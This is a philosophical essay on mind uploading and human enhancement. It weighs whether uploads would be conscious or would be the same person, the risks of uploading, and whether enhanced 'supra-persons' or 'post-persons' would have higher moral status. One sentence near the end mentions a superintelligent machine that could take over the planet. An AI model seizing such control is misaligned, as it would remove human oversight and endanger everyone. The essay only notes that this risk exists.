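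Fear of death could be a good reason to want uploading but a bad reason to believe that people survive it. In the study with the capsule, people who were more anxious about death approved of the scientist's actions more, though not in every analysis. Laakasuo, Sundvall and colleagues, in *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?*, also cite evidence that people who fear death are more likely to approve of uploading. Suppose the woman's neighbour accepted the procedure because he was afraid to die. If uploading does save people from death, his fear was a sensible reason to want it. But he also had to believe that the person who woke up in the computer would be him, and his fear would make him want to believe that whether or not it was true.

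## Would an uploaded human lose anything that matters?

To find out whether the neighbour survived, we have to look at what the procedure did to his brain and at what a person needs to go on existing, because his fear of death is not evidence either way.

### Scan, model, run

*The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, by Bostrom and Yudkowsky, describes one way to upload someone. Technicians turn the brain into a glassy solid, cut it into thin slices and scan the slices with automated microscopes to map all the neurons and their connections. They combine the map with a theory of how each type of neuron and connection behaves, and run the resulting model on a powerful computer. The upload can then live in a virtual world or control a robot body.

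This method copies the brain and destroys it. The philosopher David Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, also describes a gradual method in which tiny machines replace the brain cells one by one, as in Laakasuo's story. Another method would scan the brain without harming it, so the original person could go on living while the upload ran. Nobody can yet do any of this to a human.

### Does the material matter?

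To judge such minds, Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose that two beings have the same moral status if they function in the same way, have the same conscious experience, and differ only in what they are made of. They think rejecting this principle would be like racism, because being made of silicon or carbon matters no more in itself than skin colour does. Bostrom called the opposite view "carbon-chauvinism" in an earlier version of the principle, in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001).

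The principle covers only beings who have the same conscious experience. Suppose the woman of forty thinks that the computer running her neighbour produces his jokes and complaints without anyone feeling anything. She can accept the principle and still deny that he matters, because she doesn't think he meets that condition. Bostrom and Yudkowsky say that their principle doesn't imply that a computer could be conscious. Her view conflicts with it only if she accepts that he feels everything he used to feel and still thinks he matters less because he runs on silicon. She would then be a human chauvinist in the Routleys' sense, unless she had some further reason for her view.

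The principle also concerns only moral status. Identical twins matter equally, but a man who marries one isn't married to the other. So the woman can doubt that the upload is conscious, or that he is her neighbour, without being prejudiced against silicon. She can also think that he has lost some of what is good about having a body.

### Would he feel anything?

Some philosophers and scientists think that only living things can be conscious. Functionalists think that consciousness depends on how a system is organised. Chalmers leans towards functionalism. He admits that nobody understands how silicon could produce experience, but points out that nobody understands how neurons do it either.

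His main argument uses the gradual method. Suppose that silicon parts slowly replace the neighbour's neurons, and that each part responds to its inputs exactly as the old neuron did. His behaviour never changes, so he goes on saying that sunsets are red and that his knee hurts. Chalmers considers three things that could happen to his consciousness:

- It could vanish suddenly. There would then be a single neuron, or even a small part of one, whose replacement turned a fully conscious man into one who felt nothing.
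- It could fade. At some point he might see the sunset in grey while sincerely insisting that it was a brilliant red, so he would be badly wrong about his own experience without being confused in any other way.
- It could remain, which Chalmers thinks is by far the most plausible.

If a person remains conscious at every step as their neurons are replaced one by one, they are still conscious after the last neuron is replaced. A copy made all at once could have the same organisation, so it should be conscious too.

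The argument assumes that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does. Even if it can, someone who thinks experience needs living cells can reply to the second possibility. The new parts would make the neighbour say that the sunset was red whether or not he saw any red, so his saying it isn't evidence that he did. We normally trust what people say about their own experience, but the two sides disagree about whether we should trust a man whose brain is being replaced with silicon. Chalmers has shown that his opponents must accept something strange. That is a reason to doubt them, but they could still be right, since the truth about consciousness may well be strange.

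Chalmers also predicts that people will stop worrying once their friends and relatives have partly silicon brains. He thinks that suspecting these people of feeling nothing will come to seem like suspecting the same of people of another ethnicity. He may be right about what people will believe. But part of our reason for thinking that people of every ethnicity feel pain is that they all have the same kind of brain, and we would not have that reason for an upload.

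The neuroscientist Anil Seth defends a biological view in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). The blog Meditations on Digital Minds disagrees with much of the paper but calls it probably the most developed case of its kind. According to the blog, Seth allows that an artificial system might be conscious if it were "in some relevant sense alive". A view like this would give the woman a theory of the mind that explains why neurons might matter, which she lacked at the start.

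A computer model of a rainstorm isn't wet, but a computer model of a calculator does calculate. Chalmers uses a similar contrast to explain the disagreement. A good enough model of a person's brain would be conscious if consciousness is like calculating, but not if it is like wetness. At present nobody knows which it is.

### Would it be him?

Chalmers points out that an upload could be conscious without being the person who was uploaded. If I had a twin identical to me down to the last molecule, he would have experiences just like mine, but I would still die if someone killed me.

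Philosophers disagree about what else survival requires. On psychological views, a person survives if someone later has memories, intentions and character that come from hers in the right way. On biological views, her brain or body has to survive. Chalmers cites a 2009 survey that asked 931 philosophers about a machine that destroys a person and builds an exact copy out of new matter. In the survey, 38% accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and 31% that she dies.

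In *The Central Dogma of Transhumanism*, the philosopher Eric Olson argues that transferring information could not move a person to a computer. One problem is that technicians could run the same scan on two computers. Both uploads would remember the neighbour's childhood, and neither would have a better claim to be him. They can't both be him, because then they would be the same person. But if neither is him, it is hard to see how he could survive when there is only one upload, since the technicians do the same thing to him in both cases.

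A common answer is that a person survives only if there is a single successor. Olson replies that Martians might be secretly scanning his brain and running a copy. Under this rule, he would then cease to exist, and the person left in his body would be someone else with false memories of his life. A defender of the rule could give priority to whoever keeps the original body, but would then have to explain why the body matters here if people can survive without it in other cases.

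Olson's other problem concerns two imaginary societies that have the same scan of Ludwig Wittgenstein's brain. The British society wants to ask a replica about his work, because it thinks the real Wittgenstein has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants to bring back the man himself to attract visitors. Olson asks what the two societies should do differently to get these different results, and there seems to be nothing they could do.

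Olson thinks the deeper cause of both problems is that we are material things, probably animals, and a material thing can't survive having all its matter replaced at once. For the same reason, you can't send a shoe by telegraph. Some transhumanists answer that a person is a pattern, which could pass from a brain to a computer as a novel passes from one copy to another. But a pattern, in this sense, never changes, whereas people wake up, get tired and learn Spanish. If a person is instead a particular thing that *has* the pattern, we still have to explain how that thing got into the computer.

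The gradual method avoids some of this. Chalmers imagines replacing 1% of a man's brain every month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any one month kills him, so he seems to survive them all. Chalmers then imagines replacing the brain over hours, over minutes and finally all at once, and asks at what speed the man would no longer survive. Opponents can answer that the intermediate stages matter. A ship remains the same ship if its crew replaces the planks one by one, but a new ship built to the same plan doesn't become the old one.

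Olson doubted that anyone accepts gradual uploading but rejects sudden uploading. Weber has since argued, in *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, that this combination is rational. Chalmers's view is similar. He is reasonably confident that people would survive gradual uploading, but he would hesitate to let anyone destroy his brain to copy it. So the woman needs to know which method her neighbour chose before she decides that he is dead.

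### Could a copy be just as good?

The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that we should care about psychological continuity, even when it doesn't amount to identity. If so, it may not matter whether the upload is strictly the same person. Olson tests this by imagining that kidnappers will scan his brain harmlessly, create an upload, and then torture either the upload or the man with his body, whichever he chooses. If uploading preserved what matters, he should be indifferent, even if he were completely selfish, but he would much rather they tortured the upload.

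Most of us would probably choose as he does. But the original survives in this case, so we would naturally expect to wake up as him. It is less clear how we would feel if the original were going to die anyway. Olson considers the suggestion that a copy has what matters only when the original is gone, and answers that what matters between two people shouldn't depend on whether a third exists. He admits that he isn't very confident and that his reactions to such cases may be mistaken.

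A copy could preserve some of what a person cares about. Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, distinguishes a type from its tokens, as a novel differs from its printed copies. He thinks uploading saves the type but not the token, and that this may be worth having. If the woman wants someone to finish her book and look after her children as she would, an upload could do both. But a copy who enjoys her daughter's wedding doesn't fulfill her wish to be there herself. Nebel's point about replacements also applies to her, because the copy's happiness wouldn't benefit the woman who died.

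### A bet against uploading

The philosopher John Searle argued that a computer only manipulates symbols and doesn't understand anything. If he was right, destroying a brain to make an upload kills the person and leaves nobody in the computer. Nicholas Agar (2011) argues in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading* that people can decide against uploading without settling whether Searle was right. Because the risk of dying this way can't be eliminated, he thinks uploading is irrational for anyone who cares about her own interests.

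The argument is known as Searle's Wager, after Pascal's argument that believing in God is prudent even if he probably doesn't exist. John Danaher, writing for IEET, quotes Agar as saying that where rational people can disagree, "you should not treat the probability of Searle being correct as zero", and that this is all the wager requires.

Neil Levy replies in *Searle's Wager* that a rule against doing anything that might kill us would rule out far too much. It would forbid the woman's drive to the chess club, since that might kill her. Levy is right that a chance of death above zero isn't enough reason to reject uploading, but the chance that uploading kills people is presumably much greater than one in a million. The remaining question is how large the chance has to be.

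Let *p* be the chance that she doesn't survive the procedure. If she would live *S* more years without uploading and *U* more years after a successful upload, then uploading gives her more expected years when (1 − *p*)*U* > *S*, or *p* < 1 − *S*/*U*. Suppose *U* is a thousand years.

| Her situation | Years left if she refuses | Uploading gives more expected years if the risk of death is below |
|---|---|---|
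| She is dying | 1 | 99.9% |
| She is healthy | 40 | 96% |
| She can take the life-extending drugs | 630 on average | 37% |

Both doubts add to the risk. If she thinks there is an 80% chance that an upload would be conscious, and a 60% chance that a conscious upload would be her, she has a 48% chance of surviving. By this reckoning, she should upload if she is dying but refuse if she can have the drugs. Agar's conclusion is therefore more convincing for people who have other ways to live longer than for those who don't.

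A healthy woman with small children may reasonably refuse a coin toss between death and a thousand years, even though it offers more years on average, because she would be risking the forty years she most wants. She also can't reduce the risk by waiting to hear from the first volunteers, because their uploads would say the volunteers had survived whether or not it was true. This supports Agar's claim that the risk can't be eliminated, although a better theory of consciousness might still reduce it.

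### What he would keep on the first day

If the neighbour did survive, how much of him is left depends on the quality of the copy. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, assume that uploading will work and ask what engineers will have to leave out. For example, when researchers reconstructed the neurons and connections of a fruit fly larva's entire brain, manual checks suggested that they had missed some connections. If connections store memories, similar mistakes in reconstructing a human brain could leave an upload with amnesia.

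Engineers could find more of the missing connections by running their software for longer, but they would find fewer with each extra hour. They would also have to choose how finely to model the brain. A 2008 report covered eleven levels of detail, from whole populations of neurons down to individual molecules. More detail costs more to run, so Linssen and Koene expect companies to sell several versions, and they worry that only rich people will be able to afford the best. They want legal and ethical standards that recommend a minimum set of tests comparing the upload's skills with the original's.

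The choice of tests for checking uploads would affect which human traits survived. If a company tested arithmetic and vocabulary but not how someone comforts a friend, it could sell an upload that passed every test but was a worse friend than the original person. Tests of behaviour also can't show whether the upload feels anything.

The neighbour would lose his body even if the copy kept all his envy and affection. A virtual body could give him the taste of coffee and the ache after a long walk, if he can feel anything at all, but he might care about more than sensations. If he loved swimming in the sea with his sister, even a perfect simulation wouldn't include the real sea or his real sister. A robot body might let him join her, though she might not enjoy it as much. He may think these losses worth bearing, and they don't make him matter less.

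An uploaded person would also no longer have a skull to keep other people out of his mind. According to a Gizmodo article on the work of the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg, people could copy an upload illegally, edit him or erase him instantly. A biological brain can be damaged too, but nobody can quickly make many copies of it.

### What he could change later

An upload could probably edit himself more easily than a person with a brain could. He might remove his envy and his need for sleep within weeks. Chalmers thinks an upload could survive even a complete redesign if he changed one component at a time and each stage was psychologically continuous with the last. But if he removed his interest in other people, his sister would lose everything she cared about in him, even though he might still be the same person.

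Backups would change what death means for an uploaded person. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg says that an upload who was destroyed while taking a risk could return from a backup without his most recent memories, which Sandberg calls a partial death. On Olson's view, though, the restored upload would be someone new, so even an upload with a backup might have reason to be careful.

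He could also change his speed. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload who runs a thousand times faster than a brain, so that one second feels to him like about 17 minutes. A ten-minute phone call from his sister would feel like a week. He would have to slow down for her or gradually stop calling. On his first day he lived at the same pace as everyone he knew, and he may not have thought of that shared pace as a human limitation worth keeping.

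### Three attitudes to uploads

The woman can refuse to upload herself without being prejudiced or certain about what would happen. She may think there is too great a risk that nobody would wake up, or that the person who woke up would be somebody else. She may also simply want to swim in the sea.

The same uncertainty is a poor reason to deny uploads moral protection. *Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for virtual animals. BioEdge quotes Sandberg's advice to assume that a copied system "could have the same mental properties as the original system" and to treat it accordingly. So if an experiment would be too painful for a mouse, we shouldn't do it to a computer model of the mouse's brain. In IEET's *How much should we care for virtual mice?* (2015), a talk, he argued that it is better to be "safe than sorry" because we can't know whether such a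 model suffers.

The reasoning is stronger for people. We lose very little by not tormenting the neighbour if he turns out to feel nothing, but if we torment him and he does feel it, we have tortured a man. The woman can therefore refuse to upload and still protect him, because she is unsure whether he is conscious. A 20% chance that he feels nothing is a good reason not to risk her life, and an 80% chance that he feels pain is an excellent reason not to cause him any. Even if she thought the chance that he feels pain was only 5%, cruelty to him would be hard to excuse.

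Some protections, such as guaranteeing every upload a living, cost more. Bostrom and Yudkowsky imagine an upload who wants as large a clan as possible and starts copying himself. The copies want the same thing, so their numbers could double within hours, and soon they can't pay for their electricity. If society had to support every copy, people who are certainly conscious might go without. Caution is therefore a stronger reason to ban tormenting uploads, or erasing or editing them without their consent, than to grant them an unlimited right to multiply at public expense.

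Doubts about identity don't weaken these protections. Even if the neighbour died on the operating table and the upload is a new person with false memories, that person can still suffer.

They do matter to the third attitude, that the upload is only a copy and has no claim to the original's relationships. Chalmers imagines that someone called Dave has a harmless scan, which leaves BioDave, who has the old body, and DigiDave, who runs on a computer. It seems natural that BioDave should keep the house and the friends. Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow for this kind of difference when they say that parents have special duties to their own child but not to another child exactly like her, although the two children would have the same moral status.

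A widow who says that an upload of her husband isn't him need not be a chauvinist. She can test her reasons by imagining that a machine had used the same scan to build him a new biological body. If she would accept that man as her husband, she objects to the upload's running on a computer, not to its being a copy. That might still be a fair objection, since she may want a husband with a body, but she shouldn't present it as a doubt about who he is.

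Bamford and Danaher argue that whether a person continues in a new form also depends on his ties to other people and on a shared belief that he is still the same person. They compare this to how Tibetan Buddhists recognise a new Dalai Lama. If they are right, the neighbour's friends partly determine whether he survives, and the woman does him more harm than she realises when she treats him as a stranger. But a shared belief can be false, as it would be if a whole village accepted an impostor as a missing man who had in fact died.

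Friendship depends on other people more than survival does, and BioDave and DigiDave could both have it, unlike a house. The woman doesn't owe a copy the closeness she had with the original. But if the upload is a copy, he still remembers their conversations, he had no say in how he came to exist, and someone he thinks of as a friend now won't speak to him. She has reason to be at least as civil to him as people usually are to new neighbours they have never met.

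## Would enhanced people matter more than unenhanced people?

Suppose a woman's uploaded neighbour enhances himself until his mind exceeds hers by more than hers exceeds a chimpanzee's. She believes that she matters more than a chimpanzee because she can reason and plan her life. By that reasoning, he seems to matter more than she does, and if one of them has to die, it should be her.

McMahan (2009), in *Cognitive Disability and Cognitive Enhancement*, calls beings with such minds supra-persons. He had genetic enhancement in mind, but the idea doesn't depend on genes. To find out whether supra-persons would have a higher moral status, he asks when it would be right to kill one individual to save others. Most people say that an innocent person is inviolable, but few of them mean it absolutely. They would accept killing one person if nothing else could prevent the murder of a large enough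 number. If we all agreed that the number was about a thousand, McMahan thinks that figures like these would not be implausible:

| Who would die | Who would live | How many lives it would take to justify the killing |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary person | Ordinary people | 1,000 |
| An ordinary person | Supra-persons | 900 |
| A supra-person | Ordinary people | 2,000 |

The numbers are only illustrations, and McMahan also mentions 950 and 1,100. But if anything like them is right, the woman will have weaker protection than she has today, although nothing about her will have changed.

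### A line or a slope?

On a graded view, moral status rises with mental capacity. This would give supra-persons a higher status than ordinary people, but it would also rank ordinary people against one another. If the relevant capacity is autonomy, for example, a woman would matter slightly more than her brother if she were more reflective than he is, and slightly less once old age had made her confused. McMahan says he knows of nobody who holds this view.

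Most philosophers who connect status with capacities prefer a threshold view, on which everyone with enough of the right capacities is a person and all persons are equal. Similarly, someone who barely passes a driving test gets the same licence as someone who passes easily. Allen Buchanan uses this view to deny that enhancement could raise anyone's status above a person's. In a passage that McMahan quotes, he says that if a person became much better at reasoning about what to do, the result would presumably be "an enhanced person, not a new kind of being". People already differ a great deal in these abilities, and we don't conclude that some of them matter more.

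One of the capacities Buchanan means is the ability to hold others to account and answer to them in turn, which helps to explain why the line falls where it does. If the neighbour wanted to use the woman in a dangerous experiment, she could ask him to justify it, consider his answer and refuse. Nobody can have that conversation with a chimpanzee. The woman can refuse and be understood even if the neighbour knows many arguments that she can't follow.

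McMahan suspects that Buchanan is right about abilities we already have. But he points out that our own abilities developed gradually from those of animals, and at some point the improvements added up to something new, such as self-consciousness. Further improvements might produce another new capacity.

One is a kind of free will that many philosophers think humans lack, the power to make choices that earlier causes don't determine. Suppose scientists proved that the neighbour had this power and the woman didn't. We might blame him more than her for telling lies, but it is hard to see why we should need to save fewer lives to justify killing her. The other is the power to experience someone else's feelings directly while reflecting on them from one's own point of view. This would make the neighbour an excellent juror. But some people are already far more compassionate than others, and we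 don't think they have a stronger right to life.

These examples therefore do little to weaken Buchanan's view. McMahan is also suspicious more generally of the idea that there is only one line, with us on the same side as every possible superior being and all the animals on the other. He says "this seems too congenial to be true", and he suspects self-interest or conceit. He is right that people tend to draw such lines just below themselves. But a belief can serve the believer's interests and still be true, as it was when slaves believed that they were their owners' equals.

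Buchanan has a harder problem with people below his threshold. Some human beings are conscious but have such severe cognitive disabilities that they will never be able to do more than the cleverest animals can. Most people think they have the same status as everyone else. If so, even an enormous difference in capacity need not affect status, which helps the woman's case for equality. But then she can't say that her capacities place her above the chimpanzee. If she appeals to her species instead, McMahan replies that supra-persons might belong to a new species, and that it would be odd to need a biologist to tell us how much they mattered. Buchanan's threshold can make the woman the equal of her neighbour, but it can't explain why a human being who will never reach it matters more than a chimpanzee, so anyone who believes that needs another reason as well.

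### Could there be a second line?

Thomas Douglas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks that Buchanan's defence fails. In *Why is it possible to enhance moral status and why doing so is wrong?*, Agar uses Douglas's distinction between strong and weak thresholds to show one way it might fail. No improvement in someone's capacities above a strong threshold raises their moral status, while above a weak threshold moderate improvements make no difference but very large ones might.

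Agar compares weak thresholds to the classes in a Spanish school. Students in the intermediate class differ in how much they know, but they all belong in that class, and there is an advanced class above it. Living people might be equal because they are all in the equivalent of the intermediate class. The equality we observe among them fits a weak threshold as well as a strong one, since none of them is far enough ahead to test the difference.

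So Buchanan can't rule out a second threshold by pointing out that we don't rank clever people above dull ones, but this doesn't give us a reason to accept one. The school has an advanced class because beginners and fluent speakers need different lessons, and we would need a comparable reason to treat supra-persons as a higher class of being. *How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Respect Post-Persons* goes further than Agar and argues that anyone who thinks persons deserve a special kind of respect must also accept a higher threshold for radically enhanced people. That seems too strong if we owe that respect to anyone who can give and ask for reasons, because ordinary people could still do so.

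Agar thinks we can't describe what would place someone above the second line, and that we should expect this. If the test is a way of reasoning, then anyone who properly understood it could do at least some of that reasoning, and would already have passed. For instance, someone who properly understands Gödel's incompleteness theorem can work through the main steps of the proof. He says we should therefore ask what much cleverer beings would conclude about status, instead of trying to imagine the test. Similarly, he believes that 0.999 recurring equals 1 because better mathematicians tell him so, even though it still seems absurd to him.

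He predicts that the cleverer beings would recognise a status above ours. We already know of three levels: rocks, which don't matter for their own sake; creatures such as sheep, which can feel; and persons. He thinks the levels are unlikely to stop with us, since reasoning can always improve. He admits that the evidence is weak, but considers it better than the evidence for intelligent life on other planets, which rests on a single example.

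The comparison flatters his argument. People who look for life elsewhere expect to find another case of something that we know exists. Agar expects something of a new kind, and three levels don't give us much reason to expect a fourth. Ice, water and steam are three states of the same substance, but nobody should infer from that alone that heating steam will produce another. (It will, in fact, but we know that from physics and not from counting.)

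Deferring to cleverer beings is also riskier in ethics than in arithmetic. A doubtful student can check that a third is 0.333 recurring and that three times this is 0.999 recurring, but the woman can't check a proof that she matters less. The beings who offer the proof also stand to gain if she believes it. Agar assumes that they would be sincere, but sincere people can still be biased in their own favour, as were the many aristocrats who believed they were better than their servants.

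### Should we avoid creating superior beings?

Agar calls beings with a higher moral status than persons "post-persons", and he thinks it would be wrong to create them. He assumes that they would treat ordinary people only in morally permissible ways, but argues that their higher status would make it permissible for them to do terrible things to us.

Emergencies in which killing one innocent person would prevent a thousand murders are rare, but opportunities to benefit from using others are much more common. We don't allow doctors to kill a healthy person in an experiment, even if it would lead to a wonderful new treatment. Agar considers two explanations. The person's ability to reason may protect her, in which case the arrival of post-persons would not affect that protection. Or she may be safe only because nobody who would benefit has a higher status than she does, in which case she would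 lose her protection once the first post-person appeared.

He prefers the second explanation because we think it is permissible to sacrifice lower beings for the benefit of higher ones in other cases. We feed carrots to rabbits, and we experiment on rhesus monkeys to find treatments for human diseases. Post-persons might need human subjects for the same reason we need monkeys, because we would be their closest relatives. We shouldn't expect much in return, either. Research on monkeys may help people with Parkinson's disease, but no hospital would put a sick monkey on the waiting list ahead of a human patient.

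However, the carrots and the monkeys fit the first explanation equally well. Neither can reason as a person can, so if reasoning is what protects people, we should expect both to lack that protection. To support the second explanation, Agar would need a case in which it is right to sacrifice someone who can reason for someone superior, and there are no such cases to observe.

Agar argues that we could have a complaint even if the post-persons' actions were justified. Suppose climate change makes food scarce and a fair system of rationing leaves some people without enough. They can blame whoever caused the shortage, but not the people who shared out the food. Similarly, the woman could blame whoever decided to create the post-persons, but not the post-persons for using her. This is a good argument, provided Agar is right about what morality would permit the post-persons to do.

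Douglas (2012), in *The Harms of Status Enhancement Could Be Compensated or Outweighed*, sympathises with the claim that post-persons are possible but rejects the conclusion that we shouldn't create them. He points out that Agar assumes post-persons would always behave well, yet predicts how we would fare under them from how people actually treat animals, which is often badly and wrongly. McMahan, for example, notes that Americans slaughter billions of animals a year, mostly after long suffering, for a difference in pleasure between meals that he considers trivial. To know how we would fare under well-behaved superiors, we would have to know how monkeys would fare if people gave them everything they were owed, including compensation for any harm. Those monkeys might be no worse off than in a world without people.

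Douglas also argues that creating post-persons could be justified even if it did leave us worse off. He imagines a world with all the animals that exist today but no persons, and a God-like observer who must decide whether to add some. Adding them would make life worse for the other animals, but many of the new persons would have rich and fulfilling lives. It isn't clear that the observer should refuse. Similarly, if post-persons would have even better lives than ours, that might outweigh the harm to us.

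Readers of this story may find it easy to approve of adding persons because they are persons themselves. The story also assumes that we have reason to create new beings because their lives would be good, which some philosophers deny. But Douglas also argues, without this assumption, that post-persons could be existing people who had chosen the treatment. They would gain stronger protection and better lives, and those gains would have to count for something alongside the woman's losses.

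### Sharing out protection

Douglas responds to the worry that enhancement would weaken our protection by arguing that, even if ordinary people became less immune to permissible harm, immunity need not be worse distributed overall. To illustrate this, we can apply McMahan's figures to a town of 100 people, measuring each person's immunity by how many people of the other kind it would take to justify killing them. Before anyone becomes a supra-person, it takes 1,000 ordinary people.

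| Residents who become supra-persons | Immunity of each ordinary resident | Immunity of each supra-person | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | – | 1,000 |
| 5 | 900 | 2,000 | 955 |
| 50 | 900 | 2,000 | 1,450 |

With these figures, average immunity rises if more than one resident in eleven has the treatment. It falls if five residents have it and rises by almost half if fifty do.

The ordinary residents will reply that, whatever the average, their own immunity has fallen in both cases. If we care most about whoever has the least protection, and count only people, the treatment seems to make things worse, because the lowest figure drops from 1,000 to 900. But the town also contains chickens, which people kill for food. If we include every creature that can be harmed, the lowest figure was always close to zero and the treatment doesn't change it. So anyone who says it would be terrible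 for us to have beings with stronger protection above us should explain why it isn't terrible for chickens to have us above them.

Douglas's answer is therefore better than it first looks, but it depends on who can get the treatment. If only five residents could afford the treatment, his answer would be little comfort to the woman. And if Buchanan is right, nobody's immunity would change, so the arithmetic wouldn't matter.

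### Equal status and bigger interests

Suppose he is right, and the woman and her neighbour have the same moral status. She could still lose out to her neighbour, because he may have more at stake. If a hospital has one liver and two patients, aged twenty and eighty, many people would give it to the younger one because that patient will probably gain more years of life, not because they think old people matter less. By the same reasoning, an enhanced patient who could expect another six hundred years would go ahead of them both.

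This casts doubt on what McMahan's figures show. He assumes that supra-persons would live much longer than we do and have a greater capacity for well-being. If it seems right that saving 900 of them could justify what would otherwise require saving 1,000 ordinary people, the reason may be that each of them has more to lose, so we don't need to suppose that they have a higher status. The figure of 2,000 is harder to explain this way, because we don't usually think that murdering a man of eighty is less wrong than murdering a man of twenty. If the years a victim has left don't affect his right not to be killed, a supra-person's extra centuries shouldn't strengthen that right either.

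Uploads could make the difference in interests much greater. If the neighbour ran a thousand times faster than a brain, a year's supply of electricity would give him a thousand years of experience. Suppose a charity has £10,000 to divide between him and the woman, who has just lost her job. Each £1,000 would increase her welfare by 1 unit and his by 20, and he is already much better off than she is. The essay *Enhancing Equality*, by Julian Savulescu, lists several theories about how to distribute enhancements justly. Applied to the charity's money, they give different results:

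| Theory | What the charity should do |
|---|---|
| Utilitarianism (produce the most good) | Give him everything, for a gain of 200 units instead of 10 |
| Rawls's view (make the worst off as well off as possible) | Give her everything |
| Prioritarianism (give some extra weight to the worse off) | Give her money only as long as a unit for her counts more than 20 times as much as a unit for him |
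| "A fair go" (give as many people as possible a decent chance of a decent life) | Make sure first that she has enough for a decent life |

None of these theories implies that either person matters more. They differ on what follows from treating people as equals when one of them can turn the same money into twenty times as much happiness. Savulescu finds the idea of a fair go plausible. It seems especially suitable here, because it would stop the neighbour's appetite for good experiences from using up everything the woman needs. But a utilitarian will say that protecting her this way sacrifices a great deal of happiness.

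Outside charities and hospitals, rights limit what people may do to satisfy a stronger interest. A woman's garden still belongs to her even if her neighbour's new senses allow him to enjoy it fifty times as much as she does.

Enhanced people may also need some things less. Someone who could switch off pain, for example, would have less need for painkillers. *Weak transhumanism* cites an argument by J. Gray that radical enhancement could even lower someone's moral status. But being harder to hurt seems to affect what a person needs rather than their moral status. Similarly, a millionaire has no claim to housing benefit but has the same right as anyone else not to be robbed.

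### Who should be afraid of whom?

Enhanced and unenhanced people may come into conflict before philosophers settle who matters more. George Annas, Lori Andrews and Rosario Isasi fear that posthumans will see ordinary humans as inferior and "fit for slavery or slaughter", and that ordinary humans, seeing the danger, may try to kill the posthumans first. The three consider genocide a predictable result, so they want the law to treat human cloning and all inheritable genetic changes as crimes against humanity.

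Bostrom's *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005) replies that enhancement probably wouldn't divide people into two distinct groups, because there would be many kinds and degrees of enhancement, and their effects would overlap with the natural differences between people. Bostrom also points out that the tallest 90% of the population could already band together and enslave the shortest 10%. Laws and institutions prevent this, even though people differ greatly in strength and intelligence.

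The example is reassuring about small differences, but tall people don't think of themselves as a group, and being tall doesn't help anyone defeat an army. When one group has had much better weapons than another and has regarded itself as superior, the results have often been as bad as Annas fears. Laws restrain the strong partly because no group is strong enough to ignore everybody else. Bostrom accepts that someone might eventually create a being, such as a superintelligent machine, that could take over the planet. He says its creator would have a duty to make sure it had humane inclinations, so he too thinks ordinary laws would not be enough in that case.

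Annas and his colleagues rightly saw that either side could start the violence. The first enhanced people would be few, and they might have more to fear from the rest of us than we would from them. Calling them potential mass murderers before any exist won't make them safer. Bostrom thinks we would prepare better by becoming more tolerant now of people who are different from us. He gives the treatment of transsexual people as an example of how far we still have to go.

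### Posthuman dignity

Francis Fukuyama warned of a less violent outcome in 2004, writing that "the first victim of transhumanism" might be equality. Liberal societies give everyone the same rights, he argues, because they believe everyone shares a human essence that matters more than differences in skin colour, beauty or intelligence. He asks what rights people will claim if they change that essence, and what rights will be left for everyone else.

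Savulescu replies that equality is an ideal about how to treat people, not a description of them, since they are born with very different bodies and abilities. If a caterer has to divide a birthday cake equally between ten children, each child should get the same amount, even if one isn't hungry or the caterer likes another best. So changing what people are like need not change how we ought to treat them.

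This answers Fukuyama if he thinks unequal abilities automatically lead to unequal rights. But the caterer example takes for granted that all ten guests have an equal claim to the cake. If the tenth guest were the family dog, nobody would think it should get a tenth. Some facts about the guests matter, and Agar thinks a big enough difference in reasoning is one of them. To reply to him, we need an argument for why all persons are equal, like Buchanan's, because the ideal of equality doesn't supply one by itself.

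Fukuyama thinks that only human beings have dignity, because of an essential quality he calls Factor X. Bostrom replies that dignity can mean either moral status, especially the right to a basic level of respect, or being worthy or excellent, as when someone behaves with dignity in defeat. He sees no reason why posthumans couldn't have both. The people in Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World*, whom bioconservatives often mention, have little dignity in the second sense. But Huxley's world controllers had deliberately stunted most of them, so they illustrate the danger of disabling people rather than of enhancing them.

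The distinction also counts against the idea that supra-persons would matter more. They might well be wiser, braver and more generous than we are, and we might admire them for it. But we already admire some people for their excellence without thinking that more lives would have to be saved to justify killing them than to justify killing anyone else. Much of the idea's appeal may come from confusing dignity as excellence with dignity as moral status.

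Bostrom suspects that Fukuyama imagines respect as a fixed quantity, so that giving more to posthumans would leave less for infants, disabled people or the unenhanced. But when Western societies extended full moral status to men without property, to women and to people who weren't white, nobody else lost theirs. This is a strong reason to admit posthumans as equals. It doesn't show what would happen if posthumans demanded higher status, because these earlier groups were asking for equal status.

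Jürgen Habermas worries that enhancement could lower someone's standing instead. A girl who knew that her parents had selected her genes might feel she could never be their equal, because she could not have designed them in return. Bostrom answers that she would have as much choice in life as if her genes had been left to chance, and perhaps more if the changes had increased her abilities. He is right about her choices. Her parents could still treat her as their product, but that would be a fault in them and would give nobody else a reason to respect her less.

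### Equal standing and unequal power

Suppose the woman's town now has several hundred enhanced residents, some of them uploads, and the council is considering one proposal to take away their votes and another to let the police question them without a lawyer. If the only reason given is that they are no longer properly human, both proposals are chauvinist in the Routleys' sense. The enhanced residents can reason, suffer and plan their lives at least as well as the councillors can, so whatever entitles the councillors to a vote and a lawyer entitles them too. If the enhanced residents took control of the council and took away everyone else's votes, they would be guilty of the same kind of prejudice.

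The council might also propose regular checks on anyone who can break into the town's bank accounts. Most of the people affected might be enhanced, but the rule concerns what they can do and would apply equally to an unenhanced person with the same ability. Similarly, boxing's weight classes stop heavyweights from fighting flyweights, but heavyweights have no reason to feel insulted by them.

One way to test a restriction is to ask whether its supporters would also impose it on ordinary humans with the same power. Many people would object if one ordinary family owned every newspaper in a town and employed all its police officers. If they object in the same way to a small group of supra-persons with that much control, they aren't being chauvinist. But if they trust the family and fear only the supra-persons, they need some evidence that the supra-persons are more likely to abuse their power.

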